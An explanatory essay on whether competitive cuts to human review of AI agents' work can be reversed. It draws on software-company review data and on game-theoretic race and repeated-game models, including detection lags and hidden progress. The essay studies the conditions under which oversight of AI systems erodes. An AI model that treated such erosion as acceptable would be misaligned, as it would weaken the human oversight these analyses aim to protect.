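# Repeated AI races and whether declines in human oversight can be reversed

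## What a ratchet in human oversight would be

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to check what an AI system has done, and to stop or correct it where needed. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence, such as writing a change to a computer program and submitting it. Companies that build or use agents have to decide how much of the agents' work people will check, and they decide again whenever the agents improve, the workload grows or a competitor starts to ship faster. Checking takes staff time and adds to wages, so a company that checks less can move ahead of its rivals, at least for a while. Cuts to oversight made for this reason may be hard to undo. Such a one-way decline is called a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. However, companies that face the same rivals year after year may be able to keep oversight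 high, or restore it when they want to.

Software companies offer good data on human oversight because programmers already have a formal habit of review. A developer submits a proposed change (a "pull request"), and a colleague normally reads it before it enters the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal for each engineer to use AI to double the number of changes they got into the code within twelve months. By April 2026 about 90% of changes carried the company's "created by AI" label, and the total volume had reached 3.1 times its level of early 2025, while the pool of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5. Over the study period the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%,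 while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The human review that remained also became less substantive. He and colleagues count a review as substantive if the reviewer wrote a comment, and the share of changes with such a review fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half. The officer's target covered only output, and review fell because changes arrived faster than people could read them.

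### Oversight level and review capacity

The oversight level is the share or depth of an AI system's work that people check, and can stop or correct, in a given period. Share and depth can differ. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% is a measure of share, and 21% is closer to a measure of depth. The level is also relative to the amount of work. The company's oversight level fell when the share of changes people looked at dropped from 89% to 68%, but because there were 3.1 times as many changes, people were still looking at more than twice as many as before, by rough arithmetic.

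Review capacity means the people, skills and routines an organisation has for checking AI work, as distinct from the checking it does today. A company that tells forty trained reviewers to read half as much can quickly reverse the order, but it cannot restore the checking as quickly if it has dismissed them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction for research inside AI companies. They separate the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves, and point out that cost or negligence can leave capacity idle. Their definition of capacity also includes monitoring software. They use "demand for oversight" for the amount the work needs, and "oversight gap" for the difference between that amount and the oversight achieved.

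The oversight level must exclude checks by automated monitors, because counting them would hide a decline in human oversight. At He and colleagues' company, a combined count of human and AI reviewers would have shown little of this decline. Excluding automated checks doesn't imply that either kind of check works better, and human review can be poor. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web-hosting company Vercel, describes a large code base where every change used to need a person's approval. More than half of those approvals came without a comment, and 18% took less than five minutes. An AI classifier now sorts the changes by risk, and an agent approves the low-risk ones, so 58% of all changes go in without a human reviewer. Engineers later reverted none of 671 low-risk changes that had skipped review, compared with 2 of 513 that people had reviewed. One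 rollback during the trial involved an incident, and it was caused by a change that the classifier had marked as high-risk and a human reviewer had approved.

These figures come from Vercel, which sells tools of this kind, and reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of reverts, and they warn of similar gaps in the measure. Still, oversight of Vercel's code base fell a long way, and the fall may have been sensible.

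### Races in which each firm chooses once

Much of the theory about competition and AI safety models it as a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later work has often built on. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, while failure is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

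Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same *s*. One team then considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing, so it gains ε*es*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so it loses ε/*n*.

The team has no reason to move when the two are equal, which gives

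*s* = µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is smaller than *en*; otherwise every team chooses full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. The word carries no praise. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams settle at a safety of one half, and five teams at one fifth, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Each of the five still wins one time in five, exactly as it would if all had taken full precautions. They have run the extra risk for nothing. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes matters worse: if every team knows every other team's capability, the chance of disaster in the same two examples goes from 50% to 67% and from 80% to 83%.

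*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

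The common mechanism is that a firm that speeds up keeps the advantage but shares the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of this effect. In his example, three competing labs pass through the last and most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, whereas under a common rule they would take 69. The inputs come largely from an invented scenario, so the numbers illustrate how strong the incentive to rush could be and are not a forecast. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can also slow firms down, because they may hold back to learn from what happens to a rival that deploys first.

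How far this applies to human review depends on who suffers when unread work turns out to be faulty. A bad change to Vercel's website hurts Vercel and its customers, but not its competitors. Such a company gains speed by cutting review but also bears most of the damage, so it has a strong reason of its own to keep the checks that catch expensive mistakes. The argument from shared danger applies much better where an agent's errors could do great harm outside the company that let them through.

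A second limit matters more for the question of reversal. In these models, each team or lab chooses only once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, describes that model as a "static" game. Gan's race lasts for months, but each lab sets the share of its computing power for research once and keeps it throughout. Armstrong and colleagues use the term "persistent ratchet effect" to mean that teams would reduce their precautions little by little until they reached the equilibrium, but nothing in the formula would keep them there. Halving the enmity doubles the safety of five teams from 0.2 to 0.4, and merging the five into two at the original enmity raises it to 0.5. The same µ, *e* and *n* always give the same *s*, whatever the teams did earlier. Such a model can explain why safety is low, but it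 assumes full reversibility. Other models let firms choose repeatedly. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms set their speed at every date.

### The ratchet test

A ratchet, then, is a process in which oversight falls easily but does not return to its former level when the cause of the fall is gone. The definition contains its own test. Identify what pushed oversight down, take it away, leave enough time, and see whether oversight comes back. (Economists also use "ratchet effect" for targets that rise after good performance, as when a manager answers a record year with a higher quota, which is a different thing.)

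Such behaviour is called hysteresis, which means that the present state depends on past conditions, so restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state. Two companies under identical pressure today might check very different shares of their agents' work because one of them went through a price war two years ago. A ratchet is the form of hysteresis in which oversight falls easily but is hard to raise again.

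A ratchet in human oversight can arise even when managers act rationally. Suppose a company gave up human review to meet a deadline, its reviewers left, and the deadline has now passed. Restoring review would bring a net benefit of 10 each quarter, starting next quarter, but a new team costs 100 today. Whether the company pays depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one quarter later is worth now. At 0.9, a benefit of 10 next quarter is worth 9 today, the one after it is worth 8.1, and all future benefits together are worth 90. That is less than the cost of a new team, so the company doesn't rebuild and the loss of oversight persists. A more patient company, with a discount factor of 0.95, values the same benefits at 190, so it rebuilds and the loss is temporary. If the company had kept its reviewers, it would have resumed review in either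 case, because it would not have had to pay for a new team.

Several other patterns look like a ratchet on a chart. The most common is a steady decline under constant pressure. Oversight may fall this way for years and still recover within a month of the pressure lifting, so whether the decline is reversible can't be tested while the pressure continues. Slow recovery is harder to tell apart from a ratchet. Recruiting and training reviewers takes time, and a company whose oversight is at 75% half a year after the pressure ended may be still recovering or stuck. Only repeated measurements over a period longer than it takes to build a team can show which. Oversight can also move in a cycle, falling in quiet years and rising after an accident. These recoveries are evidence against a ratchet, unless each one stops short of the one before. Recovery can also be partial. A company whose oversight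 went from 89% to 68% and then back to 80% has recovered 12 of the 21 points it lost.

Neither of the two software companies has yet applied the test. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, before the target's twelve months were over. Even if the company later withdrew the target, the result might show little, because the study ties the rise in output to when each developer adopted AI tools and hardly at all to when the target was announced. If the company dropped the target but kept the tools, changes would keep arriving at much the same rate and review would probably stay low, because the real cause would remain. The study also doesn't measure pressure from competitors. Vercel did plan for a reversal by setting, before its trial, the conditions that would end it: reverts above 5.1% of changes (three times the usual rate), more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or staff turning against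 the scheme. None of these happened, and the company made the arrangement permanent. Its engineers still choose to review 43% of the low-risk changes, so for now the company still has reviewers and the habit of review.

### Why oversight might stay down, and why it might not

Researchers have proposed four things that could keep human oversight low after the pressure of a race has gone. The first is lost capacity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both argue that people who no longer do the work, or who only watch a machine do it, lose the skill to judge it. The second is sunk investment, because a company that has paid to rebuild its operations around unreviewed work cannot recover that money and would have to pay again to return. The third is lock-in. Once suppliers, customers and software tools have adapted to the faster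 way of working, it becomes expensive for one company to abandon it. Fourth, norms can shift, so that after a long run of unreviewed changes with no visible harm, staff come to see them as normal.

Two other accounts dispute the premise. The first holds that rivals who expect to compete repeatedly can sustain a high level of oversight, because each knows that if it cuts oversight, the others will respond with cuts of their own. The second holds that oversight falls because the agents make fewer mistakes that matter, and that a company that does not return to its old level no longer needs it.

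## When repeated play lets rivals keep oversight high

Most of the race models above let each firm choose only once. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same situation many times, so each can base its next choice on what the others did. A small example with two firms shows how much oversight repetition can support and what that level depends on.

### Two firms that choose every month

Each month, two firms that run similar AI agents choose their oversight levels, *h*₁ and *h*₂, between 0 (people check nothing) and 1 (people check everything). The first firm then earns

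0.4(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − *h*₁²/2

and the second earns the same with the roles swapped. Both firms benefit from each other's checking, because a bad failure at either one scares off customers of both. The squared term is the firm's own cost, in reviewers' wages and lost speed.

If the firms meet only once, each raises oversight until the cost of a little more (*h* per unit, at level *h*) equals the 0.4 per unit it brings in. Each therefore chooses 0.4, whatever the other does. Each unit also brings the rival 0.4, so the pair gains 0.8 per unit, and their joint earnings are highest when both choose 0.8. Each then earns 0.32 a month instead of 0.24. But a firm that drops to 0.4 while its rival stays at 0.8 earns 0.40 and leaves the rival with 0.16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms earn more when both keep oversight high than when both keep it low, but each can earn more by cutting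 its own.

Now let them meet every month, and let both use a grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until a rival defects and then never cooperates again. They agree on some level *h* above 0.4, and if either firm checks less than that, both choose 0.4 for ever after. A firm that cheats will go straight to 0.4 and gain (*h* − 0.4)²/2 that month. From the next month on, it loses (*h* − 0.4)(1.2 − *h*)/2 every month compared with keeping the agreement. With a discount factor δ, all those future losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) times one month's loss today. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the gain is no larger than this, which simplifies to

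*h* ≤ 0.4 + 0.8δ

with a cap at 0.8, since neither firm wants to go higher. Firms that care nothing for the future (δ = 0) are back at 0.4. At δ = 0.25 they can hold 0.6, and from δ = 0.5 upward they can hold the full 0.8.

The calculation so far assumes that the rival discovers a cut within a month. If there is instead a detection lag of *L* months, the cheater collects the gain *L* times before the losses begin, and the sustainable level becomes 0.4 + 0.8δ^*L*. At a monthly δ of 0.9, the firms can still hold 0.8 with a lag of six months. With a lag of twelve months, δ^*L* is 0.28 and the sustainable level falls to about 0.63.

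| Detection lag | Highest sustainable oversight, δ = 0.9 | Highest sustainable oversight, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 months | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 12 months | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 24 months | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 36 months | 0.42 | 0.53 |

A firm with a δ of 0.9 a month is very impatient by ordinary business standards, since it values a payoff a year away at 28% of the same payoff today. Interest rates alone would not produce a δ this low, but a fast race might, because δ also reflects the chance that the competition ends. A firm with a pure monthly discount factor of 0.99 that sees a 9% chance each month that the competition will end behaves as if δ were about 0.90.

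Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove the general version of this step. If everyone learns of each action within *K* rounds, players can treat the repeated game as *K* + 1 separate games played in rotation, and respond to a move only when the same game is next played. Each game has a discount factor of δ^(*K*+1), which is the formula above with *L* = *K* + 1. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model AI races and find that two firms may race until disaster strikes if detection is slow enough.

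### The folk theorem

The best-known general result about repeated games is the folk theorem. In its standard form, it holds that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the players are patient enough and the outcome meets two conditions. Some combination of the players' actions must be able to produce it on average, and it must give each player more than that player could secure if the others were as hostile as possible. The equilibria are also "subgame-perfect", which means that no player would want to be the only one to back out of a threat when the time came to carry it out.

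This theorem covers bad outcomes as well as the good ones that appeal to optimists about voluntary restraint. In the two-firm example, a firm can secure a payoff of 0.08 even if its rival does its worst and checks nothing. Any common level of oversight above roughly 0.11 gives both firms more than that, so patient firms could settle at 0.8, 0.4 or even 0.2, which is below what each firm would choose alone. To see how 0.2 could last, suppose each firm expects any departure from it to be followed by a month in which neither checks anything, and then by a return to 0.2. A firm that raises its oversight to 0.4 gains 0.02 this month and loses 0.14 the next. If it refuses to go along with the month of no checking, that month starts again. At δ = 0.9, neither firm has a reason to depart from this pattern.

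Nobody would design such an arrangement, and the more likely bad outcome is that both firms choose 0.4 every month because each expects the other to. This is an equilibrium at any δ. Repetition makes high oversight possible, but whether firms reach it depends on what they expect of one another, which the theorem does not determine. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also finds a range of risk in which racing and restraint are both equilibria.

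### What weakens the threat

The threat works only if there is a later month in which to carry it out. If both firms know that month 36 is the last, they will both choose 0.4 in that month because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will do so whatever happens in month 35, the threat can't deter them in that month either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Cooperation unravels this way only if the firms know the end date. If the race might end in any given month, they discount the future more heavily but can still cooperate.

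Cooperation is harder to sustain when cheating could help a firm win a decisive prize. At 0.8 and δ = 0.9, cheating for a month gains a firm 0.08 but loses it 0.72 later, so the threat of punishment easily deters cheating. But if a month of cheating also raises the firm's chance of winning a large prize by five percentage points, the firm will cheat when the prize is worth more than 12.8, four times the value of cooperating forever. That is a lot for an ordinary product, but some people in AI expect the first company to reach a certain capability to win far more. And if winning ends the competition, the winner never faces the punishment.

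Higher stakes can sometimes favor restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing toward a transformative AI system. In their deal, the leader shares its older discoveries, the laggard gives up research, and a grim trigger enforces the terms. For some parameters, a bigger prize makes the deal easier to reach, because a leader with more to lose has more reason to offer concessions to a rival close behind it. The deal works by settling in advance who gets the prize, so two companies that both hope to win would find it hard to accept.

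Having more firms also makes high oversight harder to sustain, though the effect may be mostly indirect. If the total benefit of a unit of checking stays at 0.8 but is split among five firms, each gets 0.16. Without cooperation, each firm then chooses an oversight level of 0.16, instead of the 0.4 chosen when there are two firms. Each has more to gain from cheating but also more to lose if cooperation collapses, so with prompt detection and δ = 0.9 the five can still sustain 0.8. With a twelve-month detection lag, they can sustain only 0.52, compared with 0.63 for two firms. In practice, differences between firms may be the bigger problem. A common level of oversight can be no higher than the least patient firm will accept, and a group of five is more likely to include a firm that is short of cash and needs a quick success.

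A new entrant has not agreed to cooperate and has no share yet in the rewards of cooperation, so the threat of losing them does little to deter it. The prospect of entry also weakens the agreement among existing firms before anyone arrives. If there is a 10% chance each month that an entrant will appear and drive everyone's oversight to 0.4, the existing firms' monthly discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Combined with a twelve-month lag, this lowers the sustainable level of oversight from 0.63 to about 0.46.

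### Punishment when nobody has cheated

A firm can seldom see how much oversight its rivals maintain. It sees their outages, their customers' complaints and the pace of their releases, all of which depend partly on luck. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied this problem in a cartel whose members agree to limit output to keep the price high. Each member sees the market price but not the others' output. Because demand fluctuates, a low price may mean that a member overproduced or only that customers bought less.

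The members therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all produce as much as they would in ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then return to the agreement. In equilibrium no member cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The members know that weak demand was the cause, but they take part anyway because no firm gains by holding back alone while the others produce more. If they all agreed to overlook low prices, nothing would deter cheating.

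The same thing can happen with oversight. Suppose both firms keep oversight at 0.8, and each month there is a 5% chance that bad luck causes a false alarm by looking like a cut. If one firm does cut, the chance of an alarm is 50%. At δ = 0.9, a punishment of three months at 0.4 is not quite enough to deter a cut, but four months is. The firms would then average four months of low oversight after every twenty months of high oversight, even though neither had broken the agreement. A grim trigger would also deter cheating, but the first false alarm would end cooperation permanently.

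So a fall in oversight across an industry doesn't prove that a company cheated. Green and Porter drew a similar lesson about prices. They argued that recurring price wars may be part of how a working cartel polices itself, though observers used to read them as repeated failed attempts to form one. Their model assumes that an industry stays much the same over time and that every firm is well informed about its rivals' costs, and neither assumption fits companies that build AI agents well. Green and Porter also think that firms would normally need an explicit agreement to coordinate anything so complicated.

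### Whether the threat is credible

Punishing a rival by cutting oversight means running less safe systems oneself. It isn't obvious that a firm would do it.

In the example, each firm's best choice is an oversight level of 0.4 whatever the other does, so once cooperation ends, neither has a reason to check more than that. But a company such as Vercel, which bears most of the damage from its own bad changes, would still do much of its checking without any agreement, so nobody would believe its threat to stop. The threat is more credible when the harm falls on outsiders.

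The punishment must also leave the cheater worse off than cooperation would, and in some races that is uncertain. In the laboratory game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Safe play yields more over the whole race only because unsafe players risk losing everything at the end. Before that risk is counted, the expected totals are 59 for a safe pair and 68 for an unsafe pair, which implies that the risk must exceed about 13% for mutual unsafe play to work as a punishment.

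The more serious objection is that the firms can renegotiate. Suppose firm 1 has cheated, and the grim trigger now calls for oversight of 0.4 forever. Each firm would lose 0.08 a month, so if firm 1 proposes going back to 0.8, firm 2 gains by agreeing. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who believe cooperation is possible won't give it up permanently because one of them cheated once. But if both firms expect cheating to be forgiven, the threat of permanent punishment no longer deters it.

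Farrell and Maskin look for agreements that survive renegotiation. They call an equilibrium "weakly renegotiation-proof" if it never puts the players in a position that both would prefer to swap for another position in the same equilibrium. A grim trigger fails this requirement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a punishment in which the cheater cooperates for a while and the victim defects can meet it.

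For the two firms, this could mean that the cheater returns to 0.8 for a month while the victim drops to 0.4, after which both return to 0.8. The victim earns 0.40 that month instead of the usual 0.32, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheater earns 0.16. It could earn 0.24 by refusing, but it would then face the same penalty the next month. If cheating is detected within a month, this works whenever δ is at least 0.5, the same condition as for the grim trigger. Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproved this using punishments that benefit the punisher.

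This solution isn't always available. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions. The two-firm case can be checked directly and doesn't depend on that proof. Farrell and Maskin show that when two firms compete only on price, an agreement that maximises their joint profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets almost a third of that profit. A very lopsided agreement between a leader and a laggard could be hard to sustain for the same reason.

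For people outside the two firms, the month of penance is better than a grim trigger, since the two oversight levels add up to 1.2 instead of 0.8. But it still requires an innocent company to check less than it should. A fine would avoid this. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) points out that competitors who receive a fine gain from the punishment and have no reason to waive it. However, the fine must be backed by a real threat in case the cheater won't pay, which limits how large it can be. After twelve undetected months at 0.4, a fine would have to be about 2.0 to cancel the gain. If refusing to pay only leads to a return to 0.4, the cheater loses 0.8 by refusing, which is less than the fine, so it will refuse.

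### The assumption that oversight can return at no cost

In all of these calculations, a firm that has dropped to 0.4 can return to 0.8 the next month for only the usual running cost. It has no reviewers to rehire or skills to rebuild, and only what the firms remember carries over from month to month. Every recovery described here depends on this. It is also why the grim trigger only looks like a ratchet. One violation keeps oversight at 0.4 permanently, but only because each firm expects the other to stay there, and they could agree to return to 0.8 at any time.

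With a cost of return, the same punishments can lower oversight permanently. In the example with false alarms, going back to cooperation after the four months is worth about 0.69 more to each firm than remaining at 0.4. If rebuilding a review team cost each firm more than that, neither would go back after the first false alarm.

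## Race models with leaders, laggards and growing risk

In the monthly game between two firms, the only thing that carries over from one month to the next is the firms' memory of earlier moves. A firm that checked too little in March starts April level with its rival, whereas in a real race it would start ahead and stay ahead even after the rival responded by cutting its own checks. Risk can also carry over, because systems that were developed faster than the safety work last year may still be in use this year. Models that include who leads, and by how much, give different results about when rivals can hold back and whether they can slow down again after a period of racing.

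### A race with a prize at the end

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of *W* rounds between two teams. In each round, each team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs *c*, while unsafe play costs nothing and makes the team *s* times as fast, so a team that always plays unsafe needs only *W*/*s* rounds to finish. In every round the teams divide a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A team that plays unsafe also risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings, with probability *p* if it never plays safe and *p*/2 if it plays safe half the time.

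Teams follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or a reciprocal strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever earns more, and calculate which strategies spread rather than working out an equilibrium.

If the prize is near and large, the benefit from each round hardly matters. Two unsafe teams share the prize just as two safe teams do, but they get it *s* times as fast if they avoid a setback. Both teams therefore do better if both are safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe play spreads through the population only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 arises because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. With *s* = 1.5,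 the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78, and when *p* is between them, unsafe play takes over even though both teams would be better off safe.

Reciprocity changes neither limit. By the time a reciprocal team responds, its rival is already a step ahead, and matching the rival's speed only keeps the gap the same. The unsafe team loses only the larger market share it would otherwise have had in the remaining rounds, which is tiny compared with the prize. More competitors make things worse. With five teams, the upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

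If the prize is thousands of rounds away, the market benefit matters more and the race resembles an ordinary repeated game. With the values Han and colleagues use (*b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5), their formulas imply that if nobody ever discovers unsafe play, unconditional safety spreads only when *p* exceeds about 0.64, but the reciprocal strategy spreads from 0.25. The reciprocal strategy does better because an unsafe team can exploit it for only one round and then faces an equally fast competitor for the rest of the race. Monitoring can also help safety spread. Once outsiders discover unsafe play in about 40% of rounds or more, unconditional safety does better than reciprocity, since a team that stays safe takes the whole market whenever its rival is exposed.

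Han and colleagues also find that teams in a long race can be too cautious. With no monitoring and *p* between 0.25 and 0.5, reciprocal teams stay safe although both would earn more by taking risks. But the measure of welfare counts only what the teams earn, so the finding may not apply to cases in which an unsafe system harms outsiders.

The same type of race can also have two stable outcomes. In the laboratory version from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, if each player must commit to being always safe or always unsafe, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 0.515 and 0.921, and the rules of the race don't determine which one the players reach.

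### When the laggard gambles

Han's reciprocal teams respond to their rival's last move but not to who is ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), makes each side's choice depend on who is ahead. Two states compete to be first to use a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. The danger disappears at level 3.

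Stafford and colleagues look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each actor's strategy is the best response to the others' and depends only on the present state of the race. They find that a laggard with little hope of winning tends to wait, while one that hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning with what it already knows will deploy at once. In the second case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then use the weaker version with more understanding. So neither a close race nor a clear lead is always safer.

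Safety improvements can also backfire. In one of their examples, where losing is only moderately bad, both states avoid the most powerful version if using it carries a risk of disaster above roughly 20%. When the risk is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy the most powerful version they can. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Similarly, when an AI agent becomes more reliable, a company might leave so much more of the agent's work unchecked that the total harm rises.

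### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which followed the 2026 calls to pace frontier AI, analyses when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A racing firm's capability grows faster than this threshold. Pacing means developing at speed *g* to keep level with it.

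The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, and is zero while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may be constant or may rise with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the existing systems are still there.

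Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival at *A*₂ earns profits at the rate

*e*^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂)

with α larger than β and both above zero. Its own progress raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them, and equal progress by both raises the profits of both. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, each earning 1 per unit of time, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant. If they pace together for ever, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no danger, so each firm's future is worth

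1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If they race together for ever, profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, and each firm's future is worth

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard varies with distance, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

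### The three regions

The main theorem describes the Markov perfect equilibria:

- **Effective hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, and no such equilibrium has firms that start level on the threshold pace for ever.
- **Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)α:** pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not.

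The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less profit growth when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. If both drop from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)α from its own slower progress but regains (1 − *g*)β because its rival also slows, for a net loss of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α. It also avoids the danger only while it leads, since a rival that overtakes it will push the frontier past the threshold anyway.

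The paper sets α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together and racing together are both equilibria. Each firm gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race, so both would prefer to pace together.

A single firm can't bring this about by slowing down. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. The hazard in this example rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a slope that gives the effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader's progress and its rival's cancel out, so the leader's profits stay flat and are worth about 0.150. What follows depends on the rival:

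- If the rival now paces as well, the rest is worth 0.220, for a total of 0.370.
- If the rival keeps racing, the leader does best to race too. The rest is then worth 0.189, for a total of 0.3396.

The leader would have earned 0.3448 if it had raced from the start against a rival that always races. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the rival will slow down too.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if the threshold is close enough. A laggard racing at full speed therefore doesn't prove that restraint has failed, though an outside observer could easily think it does.

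The theorem also implies that a smaller danger can be harder to manage. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms race even though doing so makes an eventual disaster certain. With *r* = 3, they value a payoff one unit of time away at only 5% of the same payoff today, and they ignore losses to anyone else. If they counted those losses, pacing would be possible over a wider range.

### Threats and hidden progress

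The firms in the pacing equilibrium don't need to remember who broke an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a grim trigger, which punishes with permanent racing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. In the worked case, that again means a hazard of 0.5 or more, so remembering past conduct doesn't widen the range of hazards that allows permanent pacing. No harsher threat is available, because a firm that starts level can guarantee itself the value of mutual racing by racing.

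Patience also helps less than the folk theorem might suggest. With a constant hazard, the discount rate appears in neither cutoff. In the monthly game, cheating brought a quick gain and a later loss, so a patient firm resisted it. Here, a firm that races grows faster but faces a greater hazard for as long as the race lasts, and putting more weight on the future makes both matter more. Patience makes a difference only if the hazard rises as the race goes on.

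Secrecy weakens the threat because it lets a cheater build a lasting lead. In another version of the model, a firm's new capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to its rival only after a deployment lag *L*. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond, and the rival cannot close it because no firm can go faster than full speed.

Take the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9. While the rival is still pacing, the cheater's profits grow at α − *g*β = 1.5. After subtracting this from the discount rate and the hazard, the effective discount rate is 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4. Once both are racing, it is 2.9. The value of cheating, counted from the day the extra capability starts to earn money, is

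1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)*e*^(−2.4*L*)

which rises from 0.345 with no lag toward 0.417 with a very long one. It passes 0.4, the value of pacing, at *L* ≈ 0.61. Any longer lag makes cheating worthwhile. The same calculation for other constant hazards gives the following results, with pacing worth 0.4 throughout.

| Hazard | Value of racing together | Equilibria when progress is visible at once | Longest lag that allows pacing |
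|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | Racing and pacing | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing only | No limit |

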